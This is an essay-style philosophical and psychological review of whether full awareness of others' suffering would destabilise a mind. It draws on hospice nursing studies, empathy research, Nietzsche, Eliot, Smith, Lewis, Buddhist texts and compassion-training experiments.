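# Would full awareness of others' suffering destabilise a mind?

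## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whether full awareness of others' suffering would destabilise a mind is a question about the limits of empathy. People who answer yes think that a mind that accurately and continuously took in how bad things are for everyone who suffers would fall ill, go numb or come to want something drastic. Nobody has ever had such awareness, so the evidence comes from people who are closer to suffering than most, such as nurses and doctors, and from experiments on how people react to others' pain. Many of the arguments come from philosophy, and some apply to artificial minds as well as human ones.

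Ingebretsen and Sagbakken (2016), in *Hospice nurses’ emotional challenges in their encounters with the dying*, interviewed ten nurses at two Danish hospices. One recalled a young woman who asked whether she was about to die. The nurse tried to remember what she had been trained to say, then gave up and asked the woman what she thought. The woman said she believed so, and she died while the nurse held her. The nurse counted it among the hardest moments of her career, because she had to stay fully present without panicking.

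### What can happen at the bedside

A nurse in that position may react in several ways, and everyday English calls nearly all of them empathy.

Someone caring for a frightened patient may catch the fear and mistake it for their own. This is emotional contagion, which Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014), in *Empathy and compassion*, describe as a precursor of empathy already present in babies. Adults are prone to it too. Malbois and Hurst-Majno (2022), in *Empathy is not so perfect!*, retell the story of Halpern, a physician who met a paralysed executive who was on a ventilator and refused therapy. She felt hopeless about going back to talk to him and blamed her inexperience, until someone pointed out that the hopelessness might be his.

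Once Halpern saw whose feeling it was, contagion had turned into affective empathy: feeling something like another's emotion because the other feels it, while knowing that it is theirs. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, set four conditions for it:

1. The observer is in an emotional state.
2. That state matches the other person's.
3. Observing or imagining the other person's state brought it about.
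4. The observer knows that the other person is its source.

Contagion fails the condition about knowing the source. Cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels, fails the condition about being in an emotional state, since the nurse can infer that her patient is terrified without being in any emotional state herself. Philosophers have some doubts about the label because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, it often covers any way of knowing another's state of mind, including a plain inference from a diagnosis, whereas "empathy" suggests knowing from the inside. Cognitive empathy can also take effort. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative exploration of “empathic labor” in Chinese hospice nurses*, interviewed 26 nurses and classed imagining and considering a patient's state as part of the job's emotional labour.

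People most often confuse the remaining two reactions. In *Distress and empathy*, Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade (1987) reviewed evidence that seeing someone in need produces two distinct kinds of feeling. People in personal distress feel alarmed, upset, disturbed or troubled, and want their own discomfort to stop. People who feel what Batson now calls empathic concern are sympathetic, moved or tender, and seem to want the other person's need to end. Distress can still lead someone to help, but mainly when helping is the easiest way to relieve their own discomfort.

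Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, treat "personal distress" and "empathic distress" as near-synonyms and group "empathic concern" and "sympathy" with "compassion". They define compassion as concern for another person's suffering and a desire to improve their welfare. Compassion does not meet De Vignemont and Singer's matching condition, because the nurse who feels compassion for a terrified woman is not terrified.

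In a comment on Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the primatologist Frans de Waal argued, more or less, that compassion needs shared feeling. He said that the other's situation becomes partly one's own, and the line between self and other matters less. Batson replied that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share. This example counts against the view that compassion requires strictly matching feelings, but it counts less against views with a looser definition of empathy. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, for example, calls an emotion empathic if it fits the other's situation better than one's own. By that definition, a passer-by who shudders at what the victim will feel on waking is empathising.

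Batson and his colleagues also asked undergraduate women to read about someone helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a student like themselves, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Their concern therefore did not depend on seeing themselves in the sufferer. But the experiment did not measure how much of Kayla's pain the women shared, so it does not count against that part of de Waal's view.

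In practice the reactions occur together. A mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, grieve for them and also resent losing the afternoon. One reaction can also turn into another. Malbois and Hurst-Majno explain that shared grief may lead to concern or, if it grows too strong, to distress. People who can regulate their emotions, working through a painful feeling without letting it take over, are less likely to end up distressed. What the observer imagines also seems to matter. Picturing oneself in the patient's place tends to produce distress as well as concern, while picturing the patient's own experience produces concern with less distress. One of the Danish nurses kept the two perspectives apart by repeating to herself, "this is not my family, this is not me."

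### Full awareness

Full awareness of others' suffering means accurately and continuously grasping how bad it is for them, across many or all sufferers. This definition leaves open whether grasping suffering involves feeling it, because including the feeling would settle the main dispute by definition.

Awareness can fall short in accuracy, in the number of sufferers it covers, and in how long it lasts. One nurse illustrated the limits of accuracy by holding her fingers about a centimetre apart to show how little of her patients' experience she could sense. An observer can also feel the wrong emotion. A doctor may feel shame on behalf of a patient who has been sexually assaulted, when the patient actually fears another attack. And some feelings are ones the observer has never had. De Vignemont and Singer doubt that someone who has never had vertigo can share it, and expect such a person to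 rely on inference instead.

As for number, De Vignemont and Singer point out that empathising with even two people can become difficult if they feel different things. A hospice nurse has a handful of patients, whereas full awareness would, in the extreme case, include everyone's suffering.

Duration matters because strain can build up. In *Challenges in Providing End‐of‐Life Nursing Care*, an interview study of nurses in Iran, a nurse with 29 years of experience said, "Every death you see changes you." The nurse had grown more cautious over the years and was still afraid.

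These can vary independently. Someone who reads that a famine has killed a million people may have the number exactly right and almost no idea what any one of those deaths was like. The nurse with the dying woman in her arms is aware of only one person's suffering, and only for a few minutes, but probably about as accurately as an outsider can be.

### Three ways to be destabilised

"Destabilise" is a vague word, and people who use it have at least three outcomes in mind.

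Breakdown is illness or incoherence. One of the Danish nurses was caring for a father of her own age who kept telling her that he was not afraid to die, he just did not want to. She wept a good deal and feared that she would break down or be unable to stay with him. (She went back, and was glad of it.)

Withdrawal is numbness or paralysis. The nurses described ways of keeping their distance that partly resemble it. A hard one was "technical busyness", in which the nurse busies herself with such authority that the wife at the bedside does not dare to ask her anything. A milder one was "wearing a coat", which meant being always gentle and friendly but avoiding any painful subject.

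Goal change means adopting drastically new aims, as when a mind gives up everything else it cared about to end suffering by any means. Nothing that drastic happened in the hospices, but many of the nurses said they had stopped putting off things they wanted to do in their own lives. They described this change of priorities as welcome.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others, and is sometimes evidence against them. Several nurses said that keeping their distance allowed them to go on facing patients, so a little withdrawal may prevent a breakdown. A mind with drastic new aims could be healthy and coherent, and whether it should be called destabilised depends partly on whether the new aims are mistaken. The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Ingebretsen and Sagbakken spoke to ten women, recruited with help from management at each hospice, and all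 were still in the job, so the sample leaves out nurses who had quit.

### The argument

De Vignemont and Singer remark in passing that if people consciously felt what everyone around them felt, all the time, they would be in "permanent emotional turmoil", with no room for emotions of their own. They meant this as a reason to think that people do *not* empathise all the time. Turned around, it becomes an argument about a mind that did:

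1. (Sharing) To grasp fully how bad someone's suffering is, a mind must share it.
2. (Cost) The more suffering a mind shares, the greater the strain on it.
3. (Limit) No mind can regulate the strain of sharing all of it.

Therefore, full awareness of suffering would destabilise any mind.

If fully understanding someone's suffering requires sharing it, then no one can understand it completely and stay calm. Batson uses the example of an accident victim to show that people can *care* about someone without sharing their feelings. This removes one reason for believing the premise, namely that concern for others requires shared feeling. It doesn't refute the premise, because someone can care about a pain he only dimly understands.

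Hoffman gives Cost some support. He expects an observer's shared distress to grow with the intensity and salience of the victim's. (He calls the shared feeling "empathic distress", a term that most of the psychologists above keep for the self-focused reaction.) Past a certain point, he argues, it becomes so unpleasant that it turns into personal distress. This seems to support Limit too, but it also raises a problem for the argument. An observer in personal distress has turned her attention to herself. If people respond to too much shared suffering this way, overload would end their awareness of the sufferer, perhaps well before it did them any lasting damage. Full awareness would then be impossible for human beings rather than destabilising.

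Cost is also weaker than it looks. If *C*(*n*) is the strain of sharing the suffering of *n* people, and *R* is the most strain a mind can regulate, Cost implies that *C* rises with *n*. But the conclusion requires *C* to exceed *R* at some point, and *C* could rise for ever without doing so. If each further sufferer added half as much strain as the one before, the total would never reach twice the strain of the first. The argument therefore depends mostly on Limit, the premise for which direct evidence is hardest to get.

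There is also an unstated assumption that a mind that cannot regulate strain will break down, withdraw or change its aims. A mind might be in dreadful pain that it cannot regulate and still remain coherent, attentive and committed to what it wanted before.

### Which minds

"Any mind" can mean any human mind as it is now. Interviews with nurses and experiments on students are directly relevant to this reading, though the usual concerns about sampling apply.

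It can also mean any evolved mind, including those of other animals and of anything that may have evolved elsewhere. We might expect natural selection to build the sharing of pain out of a creature's own capacity for pain, and to give the creature only as much power to regulate shared pain as its ordinary life required. This idea has some merit, but selection also seems to build in filters. De Waal cites research in which mice became more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if the two knew each other. A fully aware creature would have to lack such filters, so studying creatures that have them gives only indirect evidence about it.

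Or it can mean any possible mind, whatever its origin, including artificial agents. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as things that act, observe the effects of their actions and adapt to the feedback. This definition doesn't require an agent to feel anything, so Sharing may not hold for all agents.

The readings are nested, so one human being who was fully aware of others' suffering and remained stable would refute the claim on every reading. Even if full awareness would destabilise every human being who ever lived, very little would follow about other minds, because a differently built mind might remain stable. A single coherent description of such a mind would refute the claim about all possible minds.

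There are four positions on the argument. Those who hold that full awareness would break any mind accept all three premises. Those who deny Limit think compassion can bear what shared distress cannot, because a mind can learn to meet suffering with warmth and a wish to help. Klimecki and Singer report that short training courses can strengthen this response. Those who deny Sharing think suffering can be fully known without being felt, so the strain of sharing it is irrelevant to their view. Those who think full awareness would change what a mind wants can accept or deny any of the three premises, because they expect knowing how bad suffering is to change a mind's aims whether or not it strains the mind.

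## The view that full awareness of suffering would break any mind

The texts that come closest to this view are older than the psychology of empathy, and none contains the whole argument. Friedrich Nietzsche describes what dwelling on misery would do to a person, and George Eliot describes what protects people from it. C. S. Lewis gave what is probably the best argument for the view, though he did not hold it.

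### What dwelling on misery would do

In aphorism 134 of *The Dawn of Day* (1881; English translation 1911), Nietzsche imagines a man who, as an experiment, looks for occasions to feel pity and repeatedly pictures the misery he might meet in his immediate surroundings. Nietzsche concludes that the man "would inevitably become melancholy and ill." He adds that a physician would also have to guard against pity, because it would paralyse him at critical moments and unnerve his "helpful and delicate hand."

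The man thinks only about the misery near him, and even that small amount makes him ill. If the suffering in one town is enough to do this, the suffering in the whole world should be far more than enough.

Nietzsche argues in aphorism 137 that people judge a death, a loss of money or a slander more soberly when it happens to somebody else. If they made it a rule to feel others' misfortunes as strongly as the sufferers do, they would take on the sufferers' exaggerations as well as their own, and this "would ruin us in a very short time." He recommends instead looking at one's own troubles as if they were a stranger's.

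But Nietzsche's account of pity weakens the case that full awareness would break a mind. He was writing against Schopenhauer, who had made pity the source of all moral action, and he denied that pity gives any special insight into another person's suffering. In aphorism 133 he asks why it upsets us to see a man spit blood, even a man we dislike, and answers that the sight exposes our helplessness or reminds us that we are in danger too. The pain we feel is "our own suffering, just as his suffering is his own." This is close to what Batson calls personal distress. If Nietzsche is right, the man in the experiment makes himself ill with his own alarm and may understand his neighbours rather badly. His collapse would show that dwelling on misery is dangerous, but much less about the effects of grasping it accurately, which is what full awareness means.

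Nietzsche also only imagines the collapse. He invites his readers to try the experiment but reports no case of anyone who did. Aphorism 143 doesn't support the view either. He claims there that life on earth would be unendurable if the impulse to care for others were twice as strong, but he means unendurable for the people being cared for, who would run away whenever a neighbour came towards them.

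### Dullness as protection

If pity is as dangerous as Nietzsche thinks, one would expect most people to be melancholy and ill already. The narrator of George Eliot's *Middlemarch* suggests that they are not because they notice very little.

In chapter 20 of *Middlemarch* (Project Gutenberg edition), Dorothea Brooke sits sobbing in an apartment in Rome, six weeks after marrying a dry and much older scholar. The narrator doubts that anyone will find this tragic, because disappointment early in a marriage is common and people are not deeply moved by what is common. The narrator adds that perhaps they could not bear to be. Seeing and feeling all ordinary human life keenly would be like hearing the grass grow and a squirrel's heart beat, and "we should die of that roar which lies on the other ..." In the narrator's view, even the quickest people are protected from this because they are "well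 wadded with stupidity."

The roar comes from all of ordinary life, including its happy parts. Growing grass and a squirrel's heartbeat are harmless, and they are deadly in the image because there is so much to hear. The passage therefore supports the claim that too much awareness of any kind could overwhelm a mind, and it supports a claim about pain only indirectly. However, Dorothea's trouble is mild by the world's standards, and if people can hardly bear to take in the disappointments of newlyweds, they are unlikely to be able to take in famines.

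The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Eliot* warns against assuming that the narrator's pronouncements are Eliot's own position. The narrator does not simply approve of the wadding either, since elsewhere in the novel she says that everyone is born in "moral stupidity" and treats this as a fault. Dorothea struggles to see that her husband has a self of his own, and to "conceive with that distinctness which is no longer reflection but feeling" how the world looks from there. That phrase comes close to the premise called Sharing in the argument above, that a vivid enough understanding of another person is itself a feeling. So *Middlemarch* has material for two of the three premises, Sharing and Limit. But Dorothea is trying to understand one man, and nothing in her effort suggests that she ought to extend it to everyone at once.

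Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, thought it "seems wisely ordered by Nature" that people take little interest in those they can neither help nor harm. In Econlib's edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he attacks "whining and melancholy moralists" who reproach people for being happy while others are in misery. He argues that sympathy with misfortunes we know nothing about is unreasonable, because for every person in misery, twenty are doing well or at least tolerably, and there is no reason to weep with the one rather than rejoice with the twenty. He also thinks such sympathy is unattainable, since those who claim to feel it are usually only affecting sadness. If anyone did attain it, he argues, it would make them miserable without helping the sufferers.

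Smith's best-known example is an earthquake that swallows up China. A humane European who hears of it expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps considers the effects on trade, and then carries on as before. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he sleeps soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he has never seen. Yet he would be horrified at sacrificing those people to save his finger. Smith attributes this horror to conscience, because he thinks fellow-feeling is far too weak to produce it. Psychologists have since run experiments on people's numbness to large numbers of victims.

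Smith gives some support to the view that full awareness would break a mind, since he agrees that a person who felt everyone's misery would be miserable. But a mind can be miserable without breaking down. The view has more trouble with Smith's point that for every person who suffers, twenty are doing well or at least tolerably. A mind that took in everybody would also take in their happiness, which might steady it. One answer is that full awareness of suffering, as defined here, does not include awareness of joy. Another is that even a mind aware of both might get little relief from the joy, since it is not obvious that other people's happiness makes a stranger's pain easier to share.

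### The sum that nobody suffers

People are also protected by the fact that nobody has to feel more than one person's pain, though this is so basic that they rarely notice it. Lewis (1940) uses this fact in *The Problem of Pain*, a Christian account of why God permits suffering, to argue against vague talk of an unimaginable sum of human misery.

Lewis asks the reader to suppose that two people sitting side by side each have a toothache of intensity *x*. Neither of them suffers 2*x*, even if we say that the room contains 2*x* of pain. He writes that nobody, at any time or place, is conscious of that combined pain. However many people are in pain, the most that anyone suffers is the largest individual pain, not the sum. Lewis concludes that once one person suffers as much as a person can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could, and a million fellow-sufferers add nothing to it.

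Lewis's conclusion is too strong. A dentist with time for both patients has a reason to treat both, because the second treatment removes a pain that the first did not. Lewis also says, earlier in the book, that the moment of pain is only the centre of a system that spreads through fear and pity. If so, a million fellow-sufferers add pain, at least for anyone who pities them. But he is right that no ordinary person feels the total.

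If Sharing is true, a fully aware mind would be the exception. It could grasp the two toothaches only by feeling both, so the composite pain that Lewis says can't be found anywhere in time or space would exist in that mind. It would face all the world's misery, while even the worst-off ordinary sufferer faces only his own share. Lewis meant his argument to make the problem of pain look smaller, but for this mind it makes the problem look much worse.

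Feeling each pain only faintly would not help much. Suppose the mind feels a hundredth of what each person feels. If the pains add up, a hundred people with toothache give it one full toothache, and a hundred million give it a million at once.

It is not clear that shared pains add up. A man with two bad teeth is worse off than a man with one, but he is not obviously in twice the pain. Lewis also assumes that there is a maximum that one person can suffer. If the fully aware mind has a maximum too, its pain would stop rising at that point, however many more people were suffering. It could not then tell a thousand victims from a million by feeling, so if grasping suffering requires sharing it, this mind would not be fully aware. If it has no maximum, it is very unlike a human mind, and we can infer little about how much it could stand from the fact that human beings break down.

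### One minute for each death

Even a mind that felt nothing would run into a problem with time. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from the French institute for demographic studies, gives a world population of 8.3 billion and a death rate of 7.7 per thousand. That makes about 63.9 million deaths a year. Imagine a mind that never sleeps and gives each death one minute of attention. A year contains about 526,000 minutes, so a single year's deaths would take

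63,900,000 ÷ 526,000 ≈ 121.5 years.

The death rate is rounded, so this could be off by nearly a year in either direction. In its first year, the mind would attend to fewer than one in a hundred of the people who died that year. At the same rate, it would need more than nine years to attend just to the young children who died in 2024, using the figure in Qazinform's *4.9M children aged under 5 died in 2024*, a news report on a United Nations study. Most suffering is not dying. If Smith's ratio of one to twenty held today (he gave no evidence for it), nearly 400 million people would be in misery at any time, and a minute for each would take about 750 years.

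So no mind that attends to one thing at a time can be fully aware of the world's suffering, whatever the truth about empathy. If it tried, it would have no time left for anything else, including helping anyone, which is a kind of paralysis. But this limit comes from the number of people rather than their pain, since attending to 63.9 million lottery winners for a minute each would take just as long.

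The sum also looks much less daunting when attention can run in parallel. About 122 observers working at the same time could keep up with every death in the world. Staffing this in eight-hour shifts, with no days off, would take roughly 365 people, fewer than many hospitals employ. Each would attend to 480 deaths per shift. That might well break them, but the cause would be what they witnessed and how often, and the calculation covers neither. None of the 365 would be aware of every death, but a single mind with 122 streams of attention would be, if only for a minute each, and the calculation doesn't imply that it would break.

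### From human minds to any mind

Nietzsche's thought experiment is about a man, Eliot's narrator worries about what "our frames" could bear, and Smith writes about human nature. Extending their claims to any possible mind requires a further argument.

The cases we know may not generalise to every mind. Every creature that anyone has seen share another's pain belongs to the same evolutionary family, so a limit they have in common might just be inherited.

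A better argument for Limit, the premise that no mind could regulate the strain, starts from what pain is. "Pain hurts," Lewis writes. "That is what the word means." If a mind can grasp pain only by having it, then any mind that grasps pain is hurt by it, whatever the mind is made of. This is a good reason to think that sharing suffering would hurt any mind, but it doesn't establish Limit. The number of sufferers is finite, and presumably each is in a finite amount of pain, so the strain of sharing all of it would be enormous but finite. To show that every possible mind would break, one has to show that no mind could have the capacity to bear that much. Human capacity is one data point, and there is no obvious reason to think that no other mind could exceed it.

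Human limits are probably products of natural selection, which is another reason to doubt that they apply to every mind. Nietzsche supports this point, although he does not put it in terms of selection, when he traces fellow-feeling to fear in aphorism 142 of *Daybreak*. Human beings, the most timid of animals, spent centuries seeing danger in everything unfamiliar, and they learned to judge the intentions of whatever they met by copying its features and bearing. This is conjecture, but if it is roughly right, people share feelings through a faculty that developed for reading whoever was in front of them. A creature that felt the pain of a hundred million strangers would have gained nothing by it, since it could not have helped them, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could bear it.

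The evolutionary reply is not conclusive, because an evolved limit can also be a necessary one. Human eyes evolved, but no eye of that size could make out a coin on the moon, because light diffracts. Perhaps something in the nature of shared suffering would likewise overwhelm any mind that took in enough of it. But anyone who claims this about every possible mind needs to say what that something is.

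Nietzsche seems to allow exceptions. He says in aphorism 136 that pity becomes an "antidote to suicide" for a people that has devoted itself for generations to the knowledge of human misery (his crude example is the Hindus). The knowledge takes their breath away, and pity brings some relief. This is hard to reconcile with the man who inevitably falls ill. In aphorism 144 he also mentions the Olympian gods, who saw the misfortunes of mankind and felt edified. Lewis's God is a more serious candidate, since an omniscient God presumably knows about both toothaches. Sharing is false if God knows them without feeling them, and Limit is false if God feels every pain there is and remains God. This is a difficulty even for people who don't believe in God, because the claim is about any possible mind and so implies that such a God is impossible.

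A defender could concede the case of the Olympians and claim only that full awareness would break any mind that feels others' pain and wants it to stop. This claim is more plausible, and it may well be true of human beings. But to show that it holds for every such mind, the defender would have to explain why a mind's capacity to bear pain could never match its capacity to take pain in, which neither Nietzsche nor Eliot does.

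## The view that compassion can bear what shared distress cannot

Nietzsche's man, who keeps picturing his neighbours' misery, seems to fall ill from his own alarm. Some Buddhists and psychologists think most people who collapse in the face of suffering are likewise overcome by their own distress, rather than by awareness of the suffering. They also think a mind can learn to turn that distress into concern for the sufferer. They therefore reject Limit, the premise that no mind could regulate the strain of sharing all the suffering there is.

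Compassion might help a mind bear pain that it still shares, by letting it regulate more of the same strain. Or compassion might replace the shared pain, leaving less strain to regulate. This second version really denies Sharing rather than Limit, because it needs a mind that can grasp suffering without sharing it. Defenders don't always say which version they hold, and their evidence is split between the two.

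### Grief, the near enemy

Buddhaghosa, a Buddhist monk in fifth-century Sri Lanka, gives an early version of this view in the *Visuddhimagga* ("The Path of Purification"), a manual of doctrine and meditation. He teaches meditators to extend four attitudes to all beings: compassion, loving-kindness, gladness at others' good fortune, and equanimity. Each attitude has a far enemy, its obvious opposite, and a near enemy, which people easily mistake for it.

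Buddhaghosa calls cruelty the far enemy of compassion and grief its near enemy. Grief resembles compassion, he says, because in both a person sees that something has gone wrong. But he means worldly grief, and the scripture he quotes describes someone who is sad about pleasant things he has lost or never got, and so is thinking about himself. Buddhaghosa's contrast between compassion and grief is close to the distinction Batson drew some fifteen centuries later between concern for a person in need and distress that one wants to be rid of. Buddhaghosa adds that compassion has failed if it produces sorrow.

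In his account, the exercise can start with the sight of a moaning beggar who has lost his hands and feet and whose wounds are full of maggots. The meditator wishes for this man to be free of his suffering, then extends the wish to other people and eventually to all beings.

Equanimity is an even-handed calm towards everyone, and later Buddhist writers credit it with keeping compassion steady. Buddhaghosa held that it too has a near enemy, the calm of people who are untroubled by suffering because they do not understand what is going on, and he counted this as a failure.

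His account is hard to apply to full awareness, though. Part of the calm comes from the belief that beings own their deeds and inherit the results, so anyone who rejects karma will need another reason to be calm in front of the beggar. Wishing that all beings were free of suffering also takes only a second or two, however many there are, and a person can do it without grasping how bad things are for any of them. Full awareness would be more like meeting the beggar again and again, once for each sufferer, and the manual doesn't show that compassion could survive that.

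### A monk in the scanner

Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist, has described how it feels to move from distress to compassion. In 2007 he lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner in Maastricht, which tracked changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while the neuroscientist Tania Singer watched the results.

Singer asked Ricard to meditate on compassion, which she then thought was the same as empathy. In the Mind & Life Podcast's *The Power of Two* (2025), she recalled expecting the brain activity she had often seen in people who knew that someone else was getting a painful shock. Instead, she saw activity in areas linked to reward and warmth. Ricard pointed out that she had not asked him to suffer with anyone.

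The next morning she did. As Ricard (2015), in *From Empathy to Compassion in a Neuroscience Laboratory*, tells it, he had watched a BBC documentary the night before about disabled children in a Romanian hospital. Most were horribly thin, and one was so frail that he had broken his leg just by walking. For an hour and a half Ricard alternated a minute of feeling their pain as intensely as he could with half a minute of rest. It soon became intolerable, and he felt powerless because he did not know how to approach the children. When Singer offered to move straight on to compassion, he agreed eagerly. He reports that the images of the children remained "just as present and strong", but that courage and love took the place of his distress. (Singer remembers the order a little differently, and has him picturing the children during the first compassion session.)

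If Ricard is right about his own mind, he remained aware of the suffering after it stopped distressing him, which fits the replacement version of the view. However, he already knew what Singer had found puzzling the day before, he had just spent over an hour picturing horrors and was glad to stop, and he belongs to a tradition that teaches that compassion has this effect. He was also picturing only a few children and one accident victim, for one morning.

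Ricard anticipates the objection that a meditator who feels better has helped only himself. He replies that distress can paralyse people and make them focus on themselves, and that a patient gains more from a calm visitor than from an overwhelmed one. Both points are plausible, but neither addresses how accurately the calm visitor understands the patient.

He also concludes that people tire of empathy, never of compassion. In the Mind & Life Podcast's *Compassion and Care* (2023), he says that people who stay in the "empathetic mode" can easily fall into distress. Singer agrees in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), where she calls "compassion fatigue" a misnomer and prefers "empathic distress fatigue". But this claim could become true by definition. If a worn-out nurse is said to have slipped from compassion into distress because she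 is worn out, exhaustion can never count as evidence against the claim. Buddhaghosa's remark that compassion fails when it produces sorrow carries the same risk. To test the claim, researchers need a way to identify compassion that doesn't depend on how well people are coping.

### A week of compassion training

Singer's group next tried to produce the effect in beginners. In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (published online in 2012), Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues compared 28 women who learned to cultivate compassion with 30 who learned a memory technique.

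The compassion group spent a six-hour day on loving-kindness meditation. They pictured someone they loved, concentrated on the warmth they felt, and extended it to themselves, someone close, a neutral person, a person in difficulty, and finally strangers and human beings in general. They had at least two more hours of supervised practice, and the 26 who handed in records practised at home for an average of 5.7 hours. The memory group spent an equally long day learning to remember lists by placing each item along an imagined route through Zurich.

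Before and after the training, each woman lay in a scanner and watched 24 silent clips, each 10 to 18 seconds long, from news and documentary footage. Half showed people in distress, and the rest showed people doing everyday things. After each clip, she rated her empathy, her positive feelings and her negative feelings from 0 to 10.

Compassion training raised positive feelings, even during the clips of distress, and memory training did not. Negative feelings did not fall, though the researchers had expected them to. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, count this in compassion's favour because it suggests that a compassionate person does not turn away from suffering. It is also the best evidence for the version of the view in which a mind continues to feel the pain, since the women apparently felt as bad as before about what they saw and felt something good as well.

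The link between empathy and distress also weakened after compassion training. Before training, the women who reported more empathy tended to feel worse (a correlation of 0.69). Afterwards the correlation was 0.15 in the compassion group and 0.82 in the memory group. This may not mean that the training separated empathy from distress. Klimecki and colleagues note that the drop may have come from the everyday clips, for which the compassion group's empathy ratings went up.

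In brain scans, compassion training was associated with more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen, the pallidum and a region of the midbrain that includes the ventral tegmental area. Earlier research had linked these areas to reward, love and attachment. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a meditator with more than 35 years of daily practice.

This evidence is limited. The researchers encouraged the women to use their training during the second set of clips, so after a week of practising warm feelings, the women knew roughly what they were supposed to report. Those who practised more did not show larger effects. The twelve clips lasted 10 to 18 seconds each, so the women watched only two to four minutes of other people's distress, without sound. A mind that copes with that might not cope with a full day of it, or with awareness of everyone's suffering.

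### Empathy first, then compassion

The group's next experiment addressed the question more directly. It tried to make people share more of others' suffering and then to undo the harm. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013, in print 2014), Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and Singer trained one group of women in empathy and then in compassion, for about a week each. A control group had two rounds of memory training. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, the empathy and compassion group had 25 women and the control group had 28, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

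Each week began with a six-hour course. In the empathy week the women imagined one person after another and tried to feel each one's suffering as their own, using phrases such as "I share your pain". In the compassion week they practised kindness towards people who suffer. According to the review, they practised for an average of about 99 minutes a day in the first week and 66 in the second. Everyone watched a new set of clips in the scanner before the training, between the two weeks and at the end.

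After the empathy week, the women felt worse when they watched people in distress, and also when they watched people walking and talking. Ricard mentions a participant who had begun to see suffering everywhere she looked on the morning train. After the compassion week, the women's negative feelings had returned to their level before any training, and their positive feelings had risen.

The empathy week gives some support to Cost, the premise that sharing more suffering strains a mind more. Just a few days of deliberate sharing made people see ordinary life more negatively. This effect is much milder than breakdown, but it looks like a step towards it.

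The evidence that compassion undid the harm is weaker, because compassion training always came second. The women's distress may have fallen in the second week because they had stopped spending an hour and a half a day telling themselves that they felt other people's pain. Or they may have got better at handling strong feelings with practice, so that almost any emotional exercise would have helped in the second week. The memory group controls for watching the clips three times, but it can't rule out either explanation because those women had no raised distress to recover from. A better design would give some women a week of empathy training followed by a week of memory training, and have others learn compassion before empathy. If distress fell as quickly after memory training, the recovery could not be attributed to compassion.

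The rise in positive feelings is better supported, because the 2012 study found it in women who had not gone through the empathy week. But compassion training did not lower negative feelings below their starting level in either study. The experiments suggest that the training adds warm feelings but leaves a normal amount of distress. They do not show that it removes distress, as Ricard says it did for him.

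The two kinds of training also changed activity in different parts of the brain. Empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which are active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. Compassion training increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers describe the two networks as non-overlapping.

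Other studies are less clear. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* describes a meta-analysis of 16 fMRI studies of compassion, which found consistent activity in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain and none in the orbitofrontal cortex. A review by Novak and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Neuroscience and Compassion*, found that results varied widely. They suggest that this may be partly because samples were small, or because some participants were empathising when they were meant to be feeling compassion. If the insula really is active during compassion, compassionate people may still be sharing some of the pain. That would fit the idea that compassion helps people bear pain, and count against the idea that it replaces the pain.

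### Longer training and stricter comparisons

Singer's ReSource project was much larger, with 332 people aged 18 to 55, none of whom had meditated before. Two main groups trained for nine months, another group trained for three, and a comparison group took the tests without any training. One three-month module trained attention, another ("Affect") trained care and compassion, and a third ("Perspective") trained people to understand others' thoughts. Each began with a three-day retreat and continued with weekly two-hour classes and daily practice on an app. The two main groups took Affect and Perspective in opposite orders, so comparisons between those two modules avoid the order problem. No module trained people only to share pain, so the project can't fix the comparison between empathy and compassion.

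In her 2025 review, Singer reports that compassion increased most after the Affect module, and that only this module increased altruistic behaviour. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose less during a socially stressful task after either Affect or Perspective. This result is often relevant to health but less so here, because the participants were facing their own stress rather than somebody else's, and learning to understand people's thoughts protected them as much as learning compassion did. The women in the earlier experiments had about a week of training, and Singer warns against expecting much from a few minutes of meditation or a weekend course, because some of the bodily skills the project measured took six to nine months to improve.

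People who sign up for compassion training expect to become more compassionate, and that expectation might account for some of the effect. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, tested this by randomly dividing 57 people into three groups for four weeks. One group of 21 practised compassion meditation with an app for about 20 minutes a day. Another group of 18 used a saltwater nasal spray that they believed contained the hormone oxytocin, which the researchers told them increases compassion. All three groups listened each day to a short life story of someone who was suffering, and the remaining 18 people did only this.

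After the training, the meditators' medial orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to stories of suffering, compared with people who had only heard the stories. A similar difference from the spray group appeared only at a more lenient statistical threshold. Ashar and colleagues conclude that placebo effects explain part of meditation's effect. They also note that several earlier studies found little or no difference between compassion meditation and other active programmes. Their meditation course was probably closer to Buddhaghosa's teaching than the loving-kindness training in Zurich was, because it taught equanimity as well as compassion, under the motto "soft front, strong back".

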